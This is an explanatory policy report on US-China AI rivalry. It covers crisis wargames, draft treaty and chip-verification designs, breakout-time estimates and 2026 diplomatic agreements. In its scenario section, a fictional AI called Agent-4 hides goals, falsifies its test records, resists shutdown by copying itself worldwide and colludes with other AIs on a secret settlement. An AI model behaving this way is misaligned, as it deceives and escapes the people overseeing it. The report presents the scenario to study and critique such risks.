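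Exercises are good at showing which options governments lack. The players in Two Moonshots needed a reliable way to check a company's claim to have built AGI. Governments would need one even if China never started a $200 billion programme, because a company could make such a claim without any foreign crisis. Exercises also help identify the factual disagreement behind a policy dispute, so that an adviser can try to settle it before a crisis.

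Crisis exercises and written scenarios cannot show how often governments would take a particular action. In twelve games of a 2024 CSIS wargame about Taiwan, the Chinese team faced a crisis because its invasion was failing. It recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of them, and three of those seven ended in a global catastrophe after the American team attacked targets such as cities. CSIS warns that these results do not give the probability of nuclear use. Even for similar teams in the same game, seven out of twelve is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 85 percent. Real leaders would also face pressures that the game did not fully represent.

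Researchers can learn even less about rare decisions from six runs. If groups playing a scenario would recommend a military strike 39 percent of the time, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of six groups did so. A researcher who saw no strike in six runs could therefore conclude only that strikes are not very common.

League and Dawson (2026) also point out, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and that games give players a strong bias towards action. The bias towards action matters a great deal for preventive attack, because a committee with two hours and a set of options is likely to recommend something, whereas real governments have considered attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have made them. Readers who treat a game's recommendation as a forecast may therefore overestimate the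 danger of an attack.

Scripts and facilitators can push results in either direction. In Two Moonshots, the intelligence reports state that China has decided to race, although Rendall and colleagues see no such determination in China so far. If the reports had said only that China might be racing, more players might have wanted to wait. The facilitator can also influence the discussion by choosing which option the committee considers first or when to end an argument.

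The committee scenarios also focus on American decisions. They can show that some people in the American role would accept an understanding with China, but not whether Chinese leaders would trust the offer. The European sessions add other governments' views, but on criminal misuse rather than a contest between great powers. An exercise with Chinese officials would be more informative if they felt free to depart from their government's public position.

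Researchers could test the effect of beliefs more directly by designing games as experiments. A War on the Rocks article describes two such games. Signal produced a large dataset on how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and Tantalus compares deterrence in cyberspace with other kinds of deterrence. In a similar game about AI, researchers could tell half the groups that a first-mover advantage would last and the other half that it would fade. If the first half then chose sabotage much more often, the belief would very probably be the cause. But researchers who need hundreds of players can rarely recruit senior officials.

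AI players would make it easy to run a crisis game many times. League and Dawson tried this with a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, but they argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Until researchers know, a thousand such games would mainly be evidence about the AI models.

### A scenario in which AI systems take sides

In most of these exercises people make all the important decisions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead imagines AI systems that bargain with governments and with each other. It revises *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the new version, the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind it, and its most capable AI resists being shut down. The story runs roughly as follows:

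1. The leading company's AI, Agent-4, has secret goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. It expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. In China it forms an alliance with the leading Chinese model, Deep-1, which also has goals of its own.
2. The US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, test each other. Agent-4 has altered its records, and the results are ambiguous, but the president orders it shut down. China freezes its copies too. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world.
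3. Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American domination. The United States offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that admit its inspectors. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4.
4. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further.
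5. The AI systems negotiate a settlement. Humans keep Earth under Elara-3's care, and the systems divide the rest of space. The improved Chinese model, now called Deep-2, gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Governments sign a public arms control treaty, but few people know about the private deal behind it.

In this story, an AI system deliberately helps to end the monopoly. China acquires an adversary that helps to mislead its researchers, whereas most discussions of theft assume that the thief gains a useful tool. A follower desperate to catch up might be especially likely to risk acquiring such an adversary. The governments that accept Agent-4's offer do so because they expect the United States to leave them behind.

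The settlement is odd under bargaining models of war. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, yet they obtain 75 percent of space. Leaving Earth aside, the American side gives up a 90 percent chance of keeping everything in return for a certain 25 percent. That makes sense only if it values avoiding the war at about 65 percent of the total. In the scenario, Elara-3 makes this concession because it is averse to both risk and human deaths, while the other two systems care little about either. An AI that shares human values could therefore be a weak negotiator against one that does not.

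The AI systems also get around the commitment problem by designing another AI, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips and enforce both agreements. States have never had an enforcer they all trusted. But making enough suitable chips takes almost a year, and for the first few months governments must shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. The scheme also requires the designers to give Consensus-1 exactly the goals they intend, which humans failed to do with Agent-4.

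The scenario's author argues that a close race among several companies would produce a greater variety of powerful AI systems, making it more likely that at least one is trustworthy and also that at least one is not. With three systems, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being trustworthy, both probabilities are 87.5 percent. It is uncertain whether the trustworthy systems could contain the others. Close competition would also put powerful AI on the market sooner, and the public might then demand more safety work.

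A detailed story can make an unlikely sequence feel plausible. If each of ten developments has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent. Kokotajlo himself finds the upheaval and the treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and the author admits to being more hopeful than the rest of the group about controlling AI. Iran's real attack on data centres in the Emirates came during a war that had already begun, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the plot.

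Kokotajlo nevertheless takes the sequence seriously because similar things often happen in the group's own exercises. That is weaker support than it sounds, because *AI 2027* also drew on wargames, and people who design both the games and the stories may build the same assumptions into each. An exercise run by sceptics of rapid AI progress would be a better test.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, describes the future its members would like governments to choose. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which is related to MAIM. Because the scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, it should be judged by whether rival governments could carry out each step and check that the others were doing the same.

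## Designs for an AI agreement and how compliance could be checked

Rivals could judge such a plan more easily if it were written as a treaty, because the drafters would have to specify what each side may do and how the others would check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a full draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

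Other designs are less restrictive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting developers train powerful models if they pass audits. It also reviews plans for a joint international laboratory that would be the only body allowed to train models above a certain size. Another approach builds the limits into the chips, so that several states share control over what the world's computing capacity can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains how such chips might work.

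| Design | What it limits | Who decides | Who keeps the technology | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | The United States and China, by consensus | Present owners, under monitoring | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Conditional treaty | Large training runs that fail audits | A network of national AI safety institutes | Developers | The institutes pause their work |
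| Joint international project | Advanced development anywhere else | The states running the project | The project | Depends on the treaty behind it |
| Shared control of computing | Whatever the agreed rules for chips forbid | The states that approve the rules | The chips' owners | Their chips stop working |

Most proposals use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models need regulation. This number is a rough guide to danger, but regulators can measure it before the model exists. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

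A conditional treaty also needs good tests of what a model can do. The government AI safety institutes that would run these tests are still learning how to do so, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A joint project would end the race among its members, but they would have to agree on who could use its models. For states that stay outside, one plan in the review would have an international body certify countries' AI rules, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

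### The MIRI draft, step by step

The draft creates an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council runs the system day to day. Its director can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries accept it.

**Training.** The rules depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
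- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

Leading developers had already exceeded these limits. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Owners could keep running those models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do.

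**Chips.** The draft measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each country would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. It would have to update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Taiwan makes most of these chips but might not be able to sign the agreement. It already lets IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and the drafters suggest something similar for AI.

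To check how chips were being used, inspectors at declared sites would monitor power consumption and network traffic, install cameras and rerun samples of the work that operators reported. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Limits on training would soon lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computation. The draft therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across scattered small clusters, or improves AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to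 track, but the drafters concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

A country that suspects a hidden project can ask the council for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Gromyko's insistence on the veto in 1946 created much the same problem. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and encouraging them to spy on each other.

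Under the draft agreement, countries should normally begin enforcement with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The member needs no prior permission, but it must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate.

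### What works now and what is still an idea

| Method | Already in use or tested | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries | Sales records, export controls | A shared international register, and chips that must prove where they are in order to work |
| Inspection of data centres | Cameras, seals and resident inspectors at nuclear sites | A trusted way for rival states to tell what AI chips are doing |
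| Limits built into hardware | Commercial encryption, prototypes of monitoring | Sealed chips that withstand attack by a state |
| Intelligence gathering | Satellites, power data, spies | Regular interviews with researchers, asylum for AI whistleblowers |
| Tests of models | Joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Tests that a developer cannot train a model to fool |

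Large sites are easy to register because they are easy to find. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Sales records would help locate smaller sites, but smuggled chips may not appear in those records.

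Inspectors have long monitored other technologies. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites around the world. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and weighed, and sometimes X-rayed, vehicles leaving them. Outside a data centre, however, inspectors could measure only its heat, power and network traffic. One simple remedy is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training because it requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. This is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train models over slow connections.

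Petrie and Aarne's design would reduce the need for inspectors. It seals each AI chip in a case with a second processor that can monitor all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The second processor can certify, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. States could require that every few months owners install an update approved by several governments, and any chip without it would stop working.

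Parts of this design existed by April 2025. Some commercial chips could encrypt the data they were working on and prove how they were configured, and engineers had published open designs for security processors. Petrie and colleagues expected the full system to take several years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls a state could not secretly defeat would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. In August 2026, Barnett wrote in *The Closing Window* that the work still needed to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

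Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the second processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests fitting two such processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But a state might need only one compromised device to smuggle out a single powerful model, and inspectors would almost certainly miss that device.

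Even a perfect device could not tell why someone was using it, so states would still need ordinary intelligence work.

### How long a cheat would need

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after it began to cheat. The draft's figures imply that an H100 can do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day in a well-run training project, so

breakout time in days = operations needed / (number of chips × 8.6 × 10¹⁹)

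Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. The next table uses 10²⁶ operations as an example and assumes that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,170 days | 390 days | 130 days |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 39 days | 13 days |
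| 100,000 | 12 days | 4 days | 1 day |

There is no good estimate of how long detection would take. Suppose intelligence agencies need 60 days to notice a secret site, the council needs 10 to investigate and governments need 20 to act, for a total of 90. Governments would then stop a project with 10,000 chips about four weeks before it finished. If the same project started a year later, it would finish three weeks before anyone noticed it.

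With a 90-day response, the agreement could at first tolerate a hidden cluster of up to about 13,000 chips. Better algorithms would reduce this to 1,000 chips, a cluster that intelligence agencies might well miss, in about two years and four months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would take 17 months. The legal limit would also weaken. At the sixfold rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. The research ban is therefore essential to the draft, but it would also be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

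Real projects would take longer than the times in the table, since developers run many experiments and some fail. But a cheat could start from an existing model. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days.

A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. Other countries would know at once but might have only days to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and rely instead on monitoring and a credible threat of force.

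### Preventing dangerous AI while preserving the balance of power

Even if nobody cheated, one country could remain far ahead. The draft lets owners run existing models, and the United States has far more computing power to run them on than China. China could not legally train a model to match the best American ones, because the draft's limit on training is lower than what those models needed. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, but Chinese leaders might think the plan preserved that lead. A conditional treaty could be worse for China, since a leading country whose models passed every safety audit could keep improving them and use them to build better weapons.

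*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers several ways to prevent this. States could cap the size of training runs or each country's total computing capacity, though a country with better algorithms would still get more from the same chips. The leader could also share access by putting an encrypted copy of its model on sealed chips in the follower's country. The follower could use the model privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back.

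Shared access could ease the commitment problem, but it depends on sealed chips that do not exist yet. With today's technology, the follower would probably have to choose between renting access, which the leader could cut off, and receiving the model weights, which would give away far more than the leader might accept.

Rivals might instead give each other the power to switch off much of their AI hardware. A follower could use this veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. This would work like MAIM without the threat of bombing, but each country's economy would depend on its rival's restraint.

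A leader would give up less by promising only to leave its rivals' nuclear deterrents alone. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Covering weapons that nobody has invented would be much harder, since inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research effort. But a follower has reason to demand a broader promise while it can, because it may be too weak to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appears.

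### What a leader could do alone

Without a treaty, a leading country could still try to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to end their independence. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this. Public promises help only a little, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care about its reputation abroad. Making a large sacrifice in advance doesn't help much either, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would be willing to make it too.

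A penalty that applies only if the leader attacks is more convincing. For instance, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. The chips would have to be worth more than the United States could gain by attacking. This is difficult to arrange because AI may make the leader much richer. Chips worth 2 percent of American output today would be worth 0.2 percent if the economy grew tenfold. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

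Changes in American law could make a surprise attack harder to order. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, including a covert one. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI-enabled weapons, which might take hours and involve no soldiers. A bill proposed in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week.

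The government could also have developers train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. But users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a rival could not rule out a secret model without the restriction. A restricted model might also help build an unrestricted successor. More speculatively, engineers might design weapons that could fire only in response to an attack.

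None of these measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile, but several weak ones together could reassure a rival that doubted either.

### Objections to a halt

Critics worry most about hidden sites. Supporters reply that a violator would have to evade several kinds of detection at once. If satellites, sales records, power data and whistleblowers each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a site in a given year, the combined chance would be 76 percent. But a competent state would plan against all four, and the draft may allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. A government could also claim to have lost some chips. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, the other members could refuse to renew it for the missing ones.

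Another objection is that the agreement relies on force. Scher and colleagues answer that the threat of force exists with or without an agreement, and that written rules make it clearer and harder to abuse. Their precedents include American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, in which much stronger countries attacked weaker ones. China or the United States would be unlikely to accept an air strike on its own territory as a "Protective Action", even if it had signed the agreement.

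The more believable penalty between great powers is that the other side starts racing again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds that this can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 if no catastrophe occurs. The state should therefore comply if it thinks a race has more than about an 11 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If it values winning at 3, the threshold rises to about 56 percent.

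This penalty works better when inspectors only check compliance than when the chips enforce the rules. Under inspection alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately. If the rules are built into its chips, it first has to find a way around them, which its rival has already done.

Critics also fear the power of whoever runs the system. Officials would track researchers and inspect private data centres, and two governments could amend the treaty for everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence. That is a strong answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see new surveillance with little benefit. States could limit abuse by applying the rules only to specialised AI chips, requiring more governments to approve changes, and guaranteeing that small clusters could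 always run without restrictions.

The draft treaty sets no end date for the halt. The drafters suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work, but the treaty doesn't include these conditions. Reviews take place every three years, and either the United States or China could block any relaxation. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, and other countries may still attack it if it resumes forbidden work. These terms could make breakout harder, but they could also discourage countries from joining. A shorter first term with agreed tests for renewal might attract more members, though the final months would be dangerous if each side expected the other to start racing.

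### Could governments lose the ability to impose a halt?

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments that delay a decision may later be unable to impose a halt. *The Closing Window* examines 15 developments that would make restraint harder. Five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need less computation, and the creation, the public release and the independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Another six, such as the spread of untracked chips, would be difficult to reverse. The remaining four, including states' refusal to accept inspections, could be reversed if leaders changed their minds.

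Creating a dangerous model would make compliance much harder to check, because its developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Normal training makes many copies, and the weights of the best open models fit on a portable drive. Once the model existed, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, as well as large training sites.

Barnett recommends measures that cost little now and keep a later halt possible. Governments could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They could also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and pay for research on monitoring.

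The argument is hard to test because it includes no deadline, and Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Someone could have used it to urge early action five years ago and could do so again in five years. Some of the damage may also fade, because AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. Untracked chips would gradually matter less if inspectors tracked all new production, unless better algorithms made the old chips more useful.

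But part of the window has probably begun to close. The MIRI draft allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues now find that coding agents are making AI research measurably more productive. A halt that began today might therefore have to control how people use existing models as well as how developers train new ones, which the drafters regarded as much harder.

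## What governments and leading developers have done so far

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. During the same months, each government worked to strengthen its own position in AI. The two countries have not agreed to limit how capable AI may become.

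### Two versions of one agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) traced the meeting to a summit between Biden and Xi the previous November. The Geneva talks produced no concrete decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024).

A few days after Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House made no formal announcement until after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and the two governments then published separate texts. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and the Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United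 States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both clauses on AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
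| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So the Super Intelligence Dialogue is about AI in general, and its name doesn't mean the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

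*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it is a reason not to treat one government's account of an unsigned understanding as the other's position.

The word "next" implies an earlier exchange. This was probably the meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, which Reuters described in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

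### What the incident channel could do

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Its main use would be to keep one country from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, a risk that a Chinese scholar warns about in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*. For example, if an American company lost control of a model during a test and the model got into a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning from Washington could help Beijing contain the damage and decide not to retaliate.

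The warning would have to be believable, because an attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose 20 percent of serious intrusions are accidents, the responsible government promptly reports 90 percent of those, and it falsely reports 10 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. About 69 percent of the incidents reported as accidents would then be accidents, and about 97 percent of unreported incidents would be attacks. A channel can therefore make silence look more suspicious, which would be dangerous if a government had said nothing only because its company had not yet told it about an accident.

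Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also hesitate to send a warning, because admitting an accident could reveal what its secret models can do.

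At the summit, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter as much as the AI channel, because in a crisis neither side may know at first whether AI is involved.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared testing methods would be the most substantial result so far, because a treaty based on audits would need tests that both governments trusted.

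It is unclear whether this exchange took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, does not mention a session of the dialogue. Neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports Bessent's interview after the trip. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. Neither account records any shared tests or agreed thresholds for an alert.

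### Human control of military AI

Bessent's interview is the main source for what the presidents agreed about weapons. He said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering the launch of any "major military operation".

These versions differ greatly in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile, which has to happen within seconds, while a rule about launching major operations would cover neither. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision.

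In the Chinese account, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military AI. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but that text does not commit the Chinese government to it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

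Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding extends that principle to other major operations. This would be useful because a person can question a false alarm before anyone acts on it. But outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program gave an order, so compliance would depend almost entirely on trust. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could keep building more capable systems, including ones that help people plan an attack.

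### Competition during the same months

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). During the visit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

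American domestic policy took the same approach. On the day Trump renamed AI, he and six technology executives signed what *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) calls a one-page voluntary pledge. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

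The administration has been stricter with China. In a memorandum before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Fudan University reports that the memorandum called for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Until then, a Chinese developer could avoid a ban on buying a chip by renting one in another country. In October, Rendall and colleagues had argued that a race was avoidable partly because Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and the new measures weaken that part of their argument.

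Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry. If he is right, China's chip shortage is partly its own choice. It seems willing to go without some computing power now to depend less on the United States later. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect more American controls to push Chinese companies further towards self-reliance.

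In July, Xi gave a speech on a global AI order, and China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. The United States would find it harder to bring countries into a coalition to contain China's AI if they had built their services on Chinese models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) presents the Shanghai conference, a G7 summit attended by AI executives and a UN meeting of all 193 member states as signs of two diverging approaches to governing AI.

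The Chinese and American governments both say they want stability, but they mean different things by it. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was speaking about relations in general, but a decisive strategic advantage in AI would violate that principle. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's 2017 national AI plan also aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

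### A company that slowed down

Some American developers have gone further than either government. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's development, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

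On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, though smaller-scale research would continue.

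The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the delay's length. It is plausible that the postponement would be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and its competitors can keep training. At the pace METR measured, three days of progress increases the length of tasks that AI can do by about 2 percent.

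The delay could set Anthropic back much more than it slows the field. If the company lost six weeks of progress and a competitor lost none, the competitor's models would gain about 30 percent in time horizon relative to Anthropic's. China would not necessarily gain as much on the United States, since another American company might take the lead. A company that paused for much longer would mostly give up its own position unless others paused too.

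The pause on releases may slow followers more than the delay in training does, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. But if Anthropic keeps building models without releasing them, foreign governments will find it harder to judge how far ahead it is. The 14-day delay is most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because it slows the step in which one model helps to build the next. But two weeks is short, and outsiders would have to take the company's word that it had waited.

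### What each step limits

| Step | Effect | Limits capability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials exchange views and perhaps testing methods | No |
| Incident channel | Governments can warn each other of accidents | No |
| Military crisis memorandum, not yet concluded | Commanders can communicate in a crisis | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | People stay involved in major military decisions | No, only use |
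| American chip controls | Chinese developers get less computing power | Yes, but only China's |
| Anthropic's delay | One company trains its next model later | Yes, for some weeks |

None of these steps limits both countries' capabilities. The only government measure among them that limits capability is one the United States imposes on its rival, and it is meant to preserve a lead rather than make AI safer.

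Analysts disagree about whether the talks will lead to more. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for establishing regular contact before an emergency. The scholar who warned about malfunctioning AI calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow topics such as safety tests, joint exercises and incident reports. The 2026 agreements start with narrow topics, as this scholar recommends.

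Sarah Kreps is more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump agreed to the channel while opposing new limits, which supports her view.

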